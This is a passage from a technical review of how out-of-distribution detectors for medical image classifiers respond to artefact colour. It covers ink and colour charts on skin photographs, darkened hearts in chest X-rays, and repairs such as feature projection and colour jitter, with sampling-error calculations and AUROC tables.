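$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.177 + 21 \times 0.0332 + 6315 \times 0.0771}{22 \times 6316}} \approx 0.059$$

The 95% interval runs from 65% to 89%, about 12 points either side of 77%. It is slightly wider than the earlier estimate based on bell curves because the formula assumes a different shape for the scores. Adding clean images would barely narrow the interval, because the last term in the numerator is by far the largest, and dividing it by $nM$ leaves roughly 0.0771 / 22, which depends only on the number of photographs with red ink.

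The same calculation gives an interval for each gap between similar and dissimilar colours with the ResNet18.

| Comparison | Gap in AUROC | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score, ink on skin | 13.3 points | 12 points |
| Negative Aware Norm, ink on skin | 27.1 points | 12 points |
| Mahalanobis score, charts | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Mahalanobis score, pills | 3.1 points | 30 points |
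| Mahalanobis score, metal nuts | 11.5 points | 30 points |

For ink on skin, the Mahalanobis gap could be from about 2 to 25 points. The gap for Negative Aware Norm is too large for the choice of photographs alone to explain, though it is the most extreme of many results. The formula is only approximate for groups of 6 to 12 images, but the pill and nut results are clearly too imprecise to confirm or refute the effect. None of these intervals accounts for choosing the best layer separately for each group.

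A fixed threshold makes it easier to see how small the sample is. When 80% of clean images pass, 54% of photographs with red ink are missed, compared with 64% of those with other ink. In a group of 22 photographs, that is the difference between 12 misses and 14.

The statistical test of red against green ink does not solve this problem, because all 25 trained classifiers were tested on the same 22 photographs of each colour. Its p-value of about 0.000003 means that red ink scored higher with at least 21 of the classifiers. The AUROCs for both colours lie roughly between 68% and 80%, but the gap between two groups of 22 photographs has a sampling error of about 17 points either way. The test therefore can't show that red ink would be easier to detect than green on new photographs.

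Another measure in the study, the area under the risk–coverage curve, makes the difference between the groups look much larger than it is. This area is an average error rate as the detector accepts more and more images, starting with the most normal-looking. It appears to depend on the proportions of ID and OOD images, although Anthony and colleagues say it does not. Maximum softmax probability has almost the same AUROC on red ink and on other ink, but its area is 0.17% for red and 15.74% for the rest.

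These values make sense if the error rate is the share of accepted images that are OOD. A detector with random scores would then get an area equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is 0.35% for red ink (22 of 6,338) and 27% for other ink (2,342 of 8,658). Most of the difference between 0.17% and 15.74% therefore comes from the number of OOD images in each test.

### Why 40 detectors are not 40 confirmations

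With the ResNet18, 27 of the 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors do better on red ink than on other ink. All 30 were tested on the same 22 photographs with red ink, so their agreement is not the very strong evidence it would be if each had been tested on different photographs. The tests of the ResNet18's layers and of the other two networks also used these 22 photographs.

The effect of shared images on precision is easy to calculate. Suppose each detector's AUROC has a sampling error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two detectors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average over $k$ detectors is

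$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

If the 40 detectors were independent and each had an error of 5.9 points, their average would have an error of 0.9 points. If the correlation between detectors were 0.8, the error of the average would be 5.3 points, only slightly less than for a single detector. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high among closely related detectors, such as the Mahalanobis score and its multi-branch version.

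The charts provide better evidence that colour has some effect. There are 947 in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, and 29 of the same 30 detectors do better on the similar group. Here too, the detectors were all tested on the same images, but there are enough images that a few unusual ones matter little. The size limit also kept about the same share of each group (37% of similar charts and 35% of dissimilar ones). But the average difference is only about 2 points, compared with 13 for the Mahalanobis score on red ink.

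A larger sample would make the result for red ink more precise but would not show that colour is the cause. If one clinic uses red pens and also draws thicker lines or has a different camera, collecting more of its photographs would reproduce the gap. Comparing red and black marks of the same size from the same clinic would reduce this problem. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts to rule out such differences but did not recolour the ink. Their study appeared in February 2026, and no independent team seems to have repeated the ink comparison on other photographs yet.

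## Experiments that change one property at a time

Photographs sorted by colour may also differ in the size and position of the marks, the clinic or the patient, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of colour. Matching the photographs would only partly solve this, because researchers can match them only on recorded properties.

Researchers can test the effect of a single property by editing images. They create a counterfactual image, which is a copy with only one property changed, such as the artefact's colour. If the detector's score changes, the edit must be the cause. But an edit can leave other traces in the image, so the detector may be reacting to those instead of the colour.

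### Recoloured charts

Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the skin photographs. To select the pixels, a person prompted Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, until its outline matched the chart. The researchers then shifted each colour channel inside the outline by a constant, so that the chart's mean colour reached a chosen target. For example, changing a red chart with a mean of (222, 52, 57) to black, with a target mean of (66, 61, 60), means subtracting 156 from every pixel's red value and adding 9 to its green and 3 to its blue. A pixel at (230, 60, 50) becomes (74, 69, 53). Shifting every pixel by the same amount preserves the differences between them, and therefore the texture, except where pixels start with a red value below 156, because that value can't go below zero.

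The researchers recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black, and the green, blue, black and grey charts the mean colour of the lesions. The lesion, patient, camera, and the chart's size and position stayed the same.

The published table shows the two groups of recoloured charts side by side, but they come from different photographs. Comparing the original charts in each group with their recoloured copies isolates the effect of the edit, so the table below arranges the AUROCs for five detectors with the ResNet18 that way.

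| Detector | Similar charts | Same charts made black | Dissimilar charts | Same charts made lesion-coloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 96.7% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| FeatureNorm | 62.4% | 46.5% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.5% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 61.7% |
| Residual | 93.1% | 67.2% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| ReAct | 51.4% | 71.2% | 51.3% | 73.9% |

The Mahalanobis score loses 2.9 points when similar charts are recoloured black and gains 0.7 points when dissimilar charts are given the lesion colour. FeatureNorm, which relies on the overall size of the features, loses 15.9 points on the blackened charts and ends up below chance. Of the 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors, 26 do worse on the black copies and 23 do better on the lesion-coloured ones.

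This comparison only works if the originals and the copies come from the same photographs. Anthony and colleagues copied all the photographs with single-colour charts, including those with large charts that they left out of their final analysis. If they also left out the copies of those photographs, as they should have, the first comparison uses 947 photographs and the second 1,186. But the paper gives no separate counts for the copies.

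In the last two rows of the table, something other than colour seems to have changed as well. Residual, which measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features, loses more than 20 points whether the charts become black or lesion-coloured. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations before computing a confidence score, gains about 20 points in both cases. Resemblance to the lesion cannot explain these changes, because each method's score moves the same way whether the charts become more or less like the lesion. The choice of settings cannot explain ReAct's gain either, because ReAct had only four settings and the best of them reached just 51% on the original charts. The edits may have left visible edges, or the sets of photographs may differ after all.

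A rough calculation can separate the two influences. Suppose that editing a chart changes the AUROC by $e$ whatever the new colour, and that moving towards the lesion colour adds $c$ while moving away from it subtracts $c$. Then

$$\text{change when made black} = e - c, \qquad \text{change when made lesion-coloured} = e + c$$

so $c$ is half the difference between the two changes. For the Mahalanobis score, the changes of −2.9 and +0.7 give a colour effect of 1.8 points and an editing effect of −1.1. For Residual, the colour effect is 1.6 points and the editing effect is −24.3.

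By this calculation, the colour effect is positive for all 30 detectors. It averages 2.9 points for the feature-based ones and 3.1 points for the confidence-based ones, so the greater sensitivity of feature-based detectors to natural ink doesn't appear here. This result depends on both edits leaving equally strong traces. The diffusion-based detector scored by mean squared error, which does not use the classifier, has a colour effect of −1.2 points.

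The choice of black is a further weakness. Anthony and colleagues picked it because detectors did worst on black artefacts in the real photographs, so the drop may come from some other property of black, such as its low brightness, rather than from its distance to the lesion colour. By the published distances, blackening moved the similar charts from about 75 to 124 units away from the lesion colour, while the other edit moved the dissimilar charts from about 127 units to zero. The second shift is more than twice as large, but the Mahalanobis score changed four times as much after the first. Turning red charts green or blue would show whether other dissimilar colours have the same effect.

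### Darkened hearts

Recolouring a chart changes the artefact but not the classifier, so the results would look much the same if networks responded less to black than to warm colours whatever their task. To test whether the ROI matters, researchers have to change the ROI and see if the preferred colour changes too.

Anthony and colleagues did this with chest X-rays. They trained a classifier on 5,213 X-rays to distinguish those showing enlarged hearts from those with no findings. The heart normally appears bright. Using existing outlines of the heart, they scaled the brightness inside it by one-third, smoothed the boundary, and trained new classifiers on the darkened X-rays. They then added small squares of varied brightness to the 1,282 held-out X-rays and computed the Mahalanobis score at the best layer of a ResNet18.

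For classifiers trained on ordinary hearts, the AUROC fell by 6.31% as the squares went from the brightest setting to the darkest. For those trained on darkened hearts, it fell by 4.28% in the opposite direction, from the darkest to the brightest. (Like the 31.5% difference between red and black ink, these may be relative changes. From a starting AUROC of 80%, a relative fall of 6.31% would be about 5 points.)

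The reversal is the strongest evidence that the ROI affects which artefacts a detector finds. If bright squares were easier to detect only because they contrast with dark lungs, or because networks respond more to bright pixels, they should have been easier to detect in both cases. The explanation must involve something that changed when the hearts became dark. Differences between patients cannot explain the reversal, because every OOD image is a copy of an ID image with a square added.

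However, darkening the heart changes the appearance of the ROI and also makes dark tones more common in the training images as a whole. A detector that found squares more easily when they matched common tones would show the same reversal, even if the classifier's task played no part. Anthony and colleagues also recomputed the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the images. The brightness scale for the squares runs from −3 to +3, apparently in these normalised units, so the brightest square may not be the same shade of grey in the two experiments.

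Two further experiments could settle whether the task matters. One would darken a region of the same size that the classifier does not use, such as part of the abdomen. If the preference for dark squares still appeared, common tones would be the better explanation. The other would leave the X-rays unchanged and train a second classifier on them for a task whose evidence lies in a darker part of the image. If the ROI matters, the preference should shift towards darker squares.

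The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one detector, one kind of network and one task, and a uniform square is much simpler than a pacemaker or a pen mark. Anthony and colleagues describe the squares as a diagnostic tool, not a model of what a hospital would see.

### The same image with and without its artefact

Another kind of edit removes the artefact. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) did this in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, a follow-up to their study of squares and rings, to find out how an artefact affects a diagnosis. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations. They then took 250 photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations, and covered each artefact by hand with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. They avoided generative models because these might add new artefacts or alter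 the signs of disease.

Confidence-based detectors rely on the assumption that an unfamiliar artefact makes the classifier less certain. The edited copies showed that the classifier was sometimes more confident with the ruler than without it. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest two reasons. The artefact may resemble a pattern associated with one of the training classes, such as a particular arrangement of light and dark. A theoretical result also shows that ReLU networks give high confidence to images very far from their training data.

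The study illustrates the rise in confidence with a few images, so it doesn't establish how common such rises are, though its detection results suggest they are common enough to matter. The table gives two AUROCs for each detector with a ResNet18. The first measures how well the detector separates images with artefacts from clean ones. The second measures failure detection, the probability that a random wrong diagnosis gets a more anomalous score than a random correct one.

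| Detector | Rulers: artefacts | Rulers: wrong diagnoses | Ultrasound: artefacts | Ultrasound: wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| DICE | 68.5% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
| Mahalanobis score | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 80.7% | 61.7% | 77.4% | 53.9% |

Maximum softmax probability was no better than chance at finding rulers, so the network was about as confident on these photographs as on clean ones. The Mahalanobis score found both kinds of artefact much more often, but on ultrasound it was barely better than chance at detecting wrong diagnoses. For rulers, the difference in failure detection with this network is only about 2 points, so the weakness of feature-based detectors is much clearer for ultrasound. DICE did well at detecting wrong diagnoses in both tests, but its settings were tuned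 on the OOD images.

A simplified example shows how a detector can be good at one job and bad at the other. Suppose a network has two features. The first separates the classes, with a mean of −2 for benign lesions and 2 for malignant ones, and a variance of 1 within each class. The second responds to rulers, and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 on clean photographs. If the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier's logit gap is four times the first feature.

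An ambiguous lesion without a ruler, at (0.2, 0), has a Mahalanobis score of 1.8² / 1 = 3.2 and a confidence of 69%. A clearly malignant lesion with a ruler, at (2, 1.5), has a score of 1.5² / 0.25 = 9 and a confidence above 99.9%. The Mahalanobis score therefore flags the malignant lesion first, although the ambiguous one is far more likely to be misdiagnosed. Maximum softmax probability flags the ambiguous lesion first. If a ruler also moved the ambiguous lesion's first feature from 0.2 to 1.5, confidence would rise to 99.8%, and maximum softmax probability would miss both the artefact and the unreliable diagnosis.

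Since the two kinds of detector have different weaknesses, Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend combining them. They first removed images that the Mahalanobis score rated as anomalous, then those with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on an artefact. However, combining the detectors leaves more patients without a diagnosis. If each detector accepted 75% of clean images and their scores were unrelated, only 56% of clean images would pass both.

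The edited copies also reveal a problem with using failure detection as a measure. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. When Anthony and Kamnitsas filtered images by confidence alone, such diagnoses made up a larger share of the accepted images with artefacts. Failure detection counts accepting them as a success, even though they depend on the artefact and may be wrong at a hospital that uses rulers differently.

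The AUROCs for finding artefacts compare images that have artefacts with clean images of other patients, not with the edited copies, so differences in lesions or equipment could still affect them. Comparing each image with its own edited copy would remove those differences, though the detector might then respond to traces left by removing the artefact. The study also did not vary the colour of the artefacts, so it does not show whether a lesion-coloured ruler would raise confidence more than a green one.

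### Images that share a background with a training class

The colour effect appears to conflict with earlier experiments in which resemblance to the training data made OOD images harder to detect. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied classifiers that learn spurious correlations, relying on a feature that usually accompanies a class but does not define it. For example, a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds may learn to use the background if most of its training images of waterbirds show them over water.

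Ming and colleagues then tested images that had the misleading feature but not the object. They used three tasks:

| Classifier's task | Misleading feature | OOD images that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Water and land scenes without these birds |
| Grey hair or other hair | Sex of the person | Bald men |
| Digit 0 or 1 | Colour of the background | Other digits on the same colours |

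The bird classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". The hair classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair. All five detectors in the study did worse on OOD images that shared the misleading feature than on images that did not. For example, the Mahalanobis score with the bird classifier had an AUROC of 82.7% on images that shared the feature and 99.5% on images that did not.

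That comparison changes many properties at once, because the OOD images without the misleading feature were house numbers and unrelated scenes. A more controlled comparison keeps the OOD images fixed and strengthens the correlation between bird type and background in the training data. Ming and colleagues did this using the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. As the share of waterbirds shown over water (and of landbirds over land) rose from 50% to 90%, the AUROC on empty scenes fell from 88.5% to 79.8%. But it fell by about as much, from 91.9% to 82.5%, on one of the sets of unrelated scenes. The four training runs within each setting also gave quite different results. The bird experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that the shared background makes the images harder to detect.

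The digit experiment is clearer and the most relevant to colour. It used four background colours. In the weakest setting, each colour was equally likely for either digit. In the strongest, 90% of the zeros had a red or purple background and 90% of the ones had a green or pink background. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the AUROC on other digits with these backgrounds fell from 98.3% to 86.7%, while on three sets of unrelated pictures it fell by 1 to 3.5 points. The extra difficulty here seems to come from the shared colours.

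Ming and colleagues also prove that such images can produce any level of confidence. Their simplified model has two equally common classes with normally distributed features. Suppose an OOD object has no features that favour either class, and let $s$ be the strength of the misleading cue and $\beta$ a measure of the classifier's reliance on it. The probability of the first class is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta s}}$$

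With $\beta = 1$, confidence is 50% when the cue is absent, 95% when $s = 1.5$ and 99% when $s = 2.3$. A confidence-based detector cannot distinguish an image with $s = 2.3$ from a clear photograph of a waterbird. The proof shows that such images exist, but not how often they occur. It does not cover detectors that use hidden layers.

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) later compared 12 detectors on the bird and hair tests and three others. In the car test, both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car, and the OOD images contain one or both of them but no car. The animal test leaves two kinds of animal out of training and shows them in familiar surroundings. The ImageNet test uses pictures, such as one of a bird feeder without a bird, that classifiers consistently mistake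 for a particular class.

| Detector | Birds | Hair | Cars | Animals | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% |

Zohrabi and colleagues propose a detector called SPROD. It splits each class into images closest to their own class mean and images closer to another class's mean, and gives each subgroup its own mean. A waterbird over land, for instance, no longer has to resemble the average waterbird. SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five tests, though one is a benchmark the team built.

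Maximum softmax probability fell below chance on hair and cars, where the classifier was more confident on a familiar setting than on a real example. The Mahalanobis score did much better than maximum softmax probability on the three tests with two classes and much worse on the two with many classes. On birds, strengthening the correlation from 50% to 90% hurt output-based detectors more than feature-based ones. Training the network further on the bird images mostly hurt the feature-based detectors.

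### Adding an artefact or replacing the object

A shared colour made unfamiliar digits harder to detect, whereas the lesion colour made charts easier to detect. This may be because the digit experiment replaced the object, while the chart experiment added charts to photographs that still showed the lesion.

A simplified example shows how this could reverse the effect of resemblance. Suppose a network has a feature that measures the amount of reddish brown in an image, and clean lesion photographs score 10 on it, give or take 1. Adding a reddish-brown chart raises the score by 3 and adding a green chart leaves it unchanged, so only the reddish-brown chart makes the photograph unusual. If an object of the same size replaces the lesion instead, a reddish-brown object keeps the score at 10 and a green one lowers it to 0, so only the green object makes the photograph unusual. The detector responds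 to the total amount of reddish brown, which an object resembling the lesion raises above normal when added beside it but keeps normal when replacing it.

The explanation fits most of the experiments above. Empty water scenes, bald men and new digits all lack the object that defines the class, and the familiar setting helps keep their features within the range the detector treats as in-distribution. Charts and squares leave the lesion or heart in place. But none of the studies compares the two situations directly, and the situations differ in other ways. For example, a background covers most of an image, while the charts covered less than a tenth of it.

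A second difference may matter just as much. In the digit experiment, a red background is evidence for one class over the other. The mean lesion colour probably doesn't favour either class, because benign and malignant lesions both contain reddish brown. In support of this, dissimilar charts were easier to detect with maximum softmax probability after they were given the lesion colour, so the colour did not make the classifier more confident.

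An artefact that favours one class could make detection easier or harder, even when it leaves the object intact. Suppose the lesion alone gives a logit gap of 2 in favour of the correct class, or 88% confidence. An artefact that adds 3 in favour of malignant raises confidence to 99% if the lesion is malignant. If the lesion is benign, the artefact changes the gap from 2 in favour of benign to 1 in favour of malignant, and confidence drops to 73%. A confidence-based detector would tend to flag the benign lesion and accept the malignant one. This could be why some of the rulers that Anthony and Kamnitsas examined raised confidence, although they too were added to intact images.

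An experiment with the skin photographs could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take photographs with small charts, make a copy of each in which healthy skin covers the lesion, and colour the chart green or reddish brown in both versions. If replacing the object is what matters, the reddish-brown chart should be easier to detect than the green one when the lesion is visible and harder when the lesion is covered. They could then repeat the test with a classifier trained on photographs in which reddish-brown objects appear mostly beside malignant lesions. If the link between colour and class is what matters, the advantage of the reddish-brown chart should shrink or reverse for malignant lesions, even when the lesion is visible.

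## Inside the classifier: a proposed cause and two attempted repairs

Anthony and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors miss some colours because changing an artefact's colour may move the classifier's features along directions in which clean training images already vary widely. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared shift by the training variance in its direction, so a large shift along these directions may add little to the score. The detector could therefore treat an image with an ink mark as normal, even though the mark looks nothing like a lesion.

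In their conference slides, Anthony and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They used it to design a repair that removes the most colour-sensitive directions from the features. They also tried a more common repair, randomly varying the colours of the training images.

### Why a large shift can get a low score

Suppose the features of clean photographs vary along two uncorrelated directions, a wide one with a variance of 25 and a narrow one with a variance of 1. Ink in a dissimilar colour shifts the features by 5 along the wide direction and 0.5 along the narrow one. Ink in a similar colour shifts them by 1 and 1.5. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the two shifts are

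$$\frac{5^2}{25} + \frac{0.5^2}{1} = 1.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1^2}{25} + \frac{1.5^2}{1} = 2.29$$

The dissimilar ink moves the features almost three times as far (5.0 units compared with 1.8) but gets the lower score.

Dividing by the variance usually helps, because many OOD images stand out most along low-variance directions. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine directions of highest variance, and 20.5% using the other 503. Yet OOD images varied more than ID images even along directions that added little to classification.

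Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found a similar pattern in medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on the features of ID images, then studied its errors in rebuilding the features of new images. For cell images, the ratio of OOD error to ID error was 1.64 times as large along low-variance directions as along high-variance ones. Across five medical test sets, applying the Mahalanobis formula to these errors gave an average AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 81.6% for an autoencoder scored by the size of its errors alone.

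The hypothesis could also explain why black ink was the hardest colour to detect and green the easiest of the dissimilar inks. Distance from the lesion colour did not predict this. Lesions range from light to dark, so black ink may move the features in a direction in which they already vary widely. Green ink may move them in a direction in which they vary little, because clean skin contains little green. If so, detection depends on how colours vary in the training images, and only indirectly on the ink's resemblance to the ROI.

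The experiment with darkened hearts could test the hypothesis further. If the hypothesis is right, dark squares should move the features along wide directions before the hearts are darkened, and bright squares should do so afterwards. However, Anthony and colleagues report their analysis of directions only for skin photographs.

### Comparing colour sensitivity with variance

For this analysis, Anthony and colleagues took features from an early layer of a ResNet18. The layer produces a grid of values for each channel, and they averaged each grid to get one number per channel. This averaging, known as pooling, dilutes small artefacts. For example, if a pen mark covers 5% of the grid and raises a channel's values there by 10, the channel's average rises by only 0.5.

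They then applied principal component analysis to the pooled features of the training images. This method finds uncorrelated directions, called principal components, and orders them by their variance $\lambda_k$. Every image with an artefact has a coordinate along each component. Let $A_k$ be the AUROC for using the coordinate along component $k$ to distinguish dissimilar artefacts from similar ones. The index of colour sensitivity is

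$$I_k = \max(A_k, \; 1 - A_k)$$

The index runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Because it does not depend on which group has the higher coordinates, $A_k$ values of 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.7.

Finally, they ranked the components by index and by variance, and found a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings, with a p-value below 0.00015. Colour sensitivity therefore tends to rise with variance in this layer, but only loosely. Variance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the index ranking (0.47² ≈ 0.22). If two components were picked at random, the one with more variance would be the more colour-sensitive about two times in three. This layer has 64 channels in a standard ResNet18, and with 64 components, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.65.

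Noise in the index may have weakened the correlation. With only 22 photographs of red ink, a component with no information about colour would have an index of about 0.55 on average. The correlation may also not be specific to colour. High-variance components tend to capture the most visible differences between images, so an index for artefact size might show the same pattern.

The index also compares artefacts only with each other, not with clean images. The hypothesis requires dissimilar ink to lie far from clean images along the high-variance components, but the index would be just as high if red ink lay far from the clean images and the other colours lay close to them.

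### Removing the most colour-sensitive directions

The repair removes the five components with the highest index, which together span what Anthony and colleagues call the nuisance subspace. If the columns of $U$ are these components, a feature vector $F$ becomes

$$F_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})F$$

The term $UU^{\top}F$ is the part of the vector in the nuisance subspace, and subtracting it leaves the rest unchanged. In the example above, removing the wide direction turns a shift of (5, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). The extra step takes about 2 milliseconds per image.

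The paper defines the nuisance subspace as a set of high-variance directions but selects the five components by index alone. The correlation is 0.47, so some of the five may not have particularly high variance.

They computed the index on photographs with colour charts and tested the repair on ink. The table gives the AUROC before and after the projection for all five detectors in their published results, including the multi-branch version of the Mahalanobis score.

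| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 77.0 → 77.5% | 63.6 → 75.8% | 96.7 → 95.8% | 95.4 → 97.7% |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 77.4 → 77.6% | 63.7 → 75.3% | 97.0 → 96.1% | 95.5 → 97.2% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1 → 75.3% | 52.9 → 74.5% | 62.4 → 75.9% | 58.1 → 76.3% |
| Negative Aware Norm | 75.6 → 75.3% | 48.5 → 76.8% | 72.5 → 77.9% | 68.1 → 77.4% |
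| XOOD-M | 80.8 → 68.5% | 63.9 → 61.0% | 88.5 → 61.2% | 84.8 → 59.8% |

For the first four detectors, the gap between red and other ink almost disappears, because other ink becomes much easier to detect and red ink stays about the same. The gap also narrows for XOOD-M, from 16.9 points to 7.5, but only because the detector gets worse on both, and its AUROC falls further on red ink. XOOD-M uses extreme activation values, which the projection may disturb by mixing the features.

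The number of directions removed matters a great deal. Anthony and colleagues tried four values with the Mahalanobis score.

| Directions removed | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 59.4% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 47.0% |

They attribute the collapse when ten directions are removed to the loss of structure the classifier needs for its task. The values for five directions match the main ink results exactly, so they probably compared the settings on the same photographs as in the final test. A hospital without labelled photographs of ink would not have known to stop at five, and removing ten would have left it with a worse detector than before.

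### Why removing a direction could help

The improvement on other ink does not follow from the hypothesis. Anthony and colleagues do not mention this, but it can be inferred from the formula for the Mahalanobis score. Each direction $i$ adds a term $a_i^2 / \lambda_i$, where $a_i$ is the image's distance from the training mean along that direction. According to the hypothesis, dissimilar ink makes some $a_i$ large, but dividing by a large $\lambda_i$ gives the shift too little weight. Removing the direction gives the shift no weight, which should make the ink harder to detect.

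The example with the wide and narrow directions confirms this. The figures in the table hold if the features of clean photographs are normally distributed and ink adds the shifts given above.

| Score | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, both directions | 72% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis, wide direction removed | 75% | 54% |
| Euclidean distance | 55% | 64% |

Removing the wide direction increases the gap from 8 points to 21. Euclidean distance, which weights both directions equally, reverses the gap but hardly improves detection of the dissimilar ink. Clean photographs typically lie about 5 units from the mean along the wide direction, so a shift of 5 units is hard to detect however much weight it gets.

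Removing a direction from the Mahalanobis score can help for two other reasons. The direction may add more noise than signal, because the term for each direction varies among clean images too. Or images with artefacts may lie closer to the training centre along that direction than clean images do. The term averages 1 for clean images, so if it averages 0.4 for inked ones, the direction makes inked images look more normal than clean ones. This could happen if most inked images came from a few clinics with similar lighting, and so varied less than the archive as a whole.

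The results for red ink also count against underweighting as the explanation for the gain. Removing the directions raised detection of dissimilar ink by 12 points, while detection of red ink stayed level. The score gives every colour the same weight within any one direction, so if dissimilar ink had moved the features farther than red ink along the removed directions, its detection should have suffered more. This suggests that red ink stood out more along these directions, at least if both results come from the same layer.

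Removing ordinary noise would not produce a gain of 12 points. With 64 independent, normally distributed features, removing five that contain no signal would raise an AUROC of 63.6% by only about half a point. Even if every inked photograph lay exactly at the training centre along all five directions, removing those directions would raise the AUROC to only about 75%, slightly below the reported 75.8%. The gain would be smaller in a layer with more features. The real features must therefore differ from this simple model, for example because some clean photographs have extreme values along the removed directions. The published tables do not name the layers, so part of the gain could also come from choosing the best layer again after the projection.

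The length of the feature vector may add extra noise. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), this length varies strongly within and between classes, which makes Mahalanobis-based detectors less accurate. Dividing each vector by its length reduces the problem and requires no OOD images. However, Di Salvo and colleagues found that normalising the features made their own method worse.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, offer a way to find out what each direction contributes. They compute the difference between its average term for OOD images and its average term for ID images:

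$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}[a_i^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[a_i^2]}{\lambda_i}$$

A negative $S_i$ for inked photographs would mean that they lie closer to the centre than clean ones along direction $i$. If $S_i$ were positive but removing the direction still improved detection, noise would be the more likely reason. In the example, the dissimilar ink has an $S_i$ of 1 along the wide direction and 0.25 along the narrow one, so both directions contain some signal.

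Janiak and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet classifiers and measured detection with only the widest or only the narrowest directions. Detection required only a few of the widest directions in some networks and most of them in others. One vision transformer did best when the score relied mainly on the narrow directions. Another network had larger values of $S_i$ than a related one but detected OOD images no better, so average separation alone does not determine performance. The same measurements on inked photographs would show whether the five removed directions were noisy or misleading.

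FeatureNorm and Negative Aware Norm need a different explanation. A plain norm adds up squared features without dividing by their variance, so large variations have the most influence. This conflicts with Anthony and colleagues' claim that FeatureNorm, like the Mahalanobis score, tends to underweight or normalise high-variance directions.

Norm-based detectors usually flag an image when its feature vector is short, so they can miss an artefact that shortens the vector in one direction and lengthens it in another. Suppose a clean photograph has features (8, 3) and ink changes them to (8.5, 1). The length stays at about 8.5, so the detector doesn't flag the image. Without the first feature, the length drops from 3 to 1, which makes the ink easy to detect. Such cancellation could explain why the two norm-based detectors gained 22 and 28 points on other ink.

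### What the transfer from charts to ink shows

Choosing the directions on charts and testing them on ink ensures that the choice does not depend on peculiarities of the inked photographs. The improvement suggests that the directions are not specific to the shape of a chart. They also seem to work for a new colour, since 63% of the photographs with other ink have purple ink and none of the charts are purple. The projected results for charts are weaker evidence, because the same photographs helped to choose the directions.

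The test does not show that the repair would work on an unknown kind of artefact. The charts and the ink come from the same archive, and the classifiers were trained on the same task. Someone also had to label more than 2,000 OOD photographs by colour to choose the directions. A hospital with such a collection could use it more directly, for instance by training a detector to recognise charts and checking whether it also flags ink. The method of Di Salvo and colleagues, by contrast, needs only ID images, without class labels.

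A simple control, which requires no OOD images, would be to remove the five components with the highest variance. If this worked as well as removing the five most colour-sensitive components, the repair would be much more practical. If it did not, variance would be a poor guide to which components harm detection. Removing five random components would show how much of the effect comes from having fewer components.

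### Random colour changes during training

The other repair, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of each training image to make the classifier less sensitive to colour. Anthony and colleagues tried a light setting, with changes of up to 20%, and a heavy one, with up to 80%. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers for each setting and compared them with the original 25.

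The table shows the average change in AUROC on ink, in percentage points, calculated from the results for all 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors.

| Detectors | Jitter | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | light | +0.9 | +4.4 |
| Feature-based | heavy | +1.1 | +6.6 |
| Confidence-based | light | −9.7 | −2.9 |
| Confidence-based | heavy | −12.2 | −2.5 |

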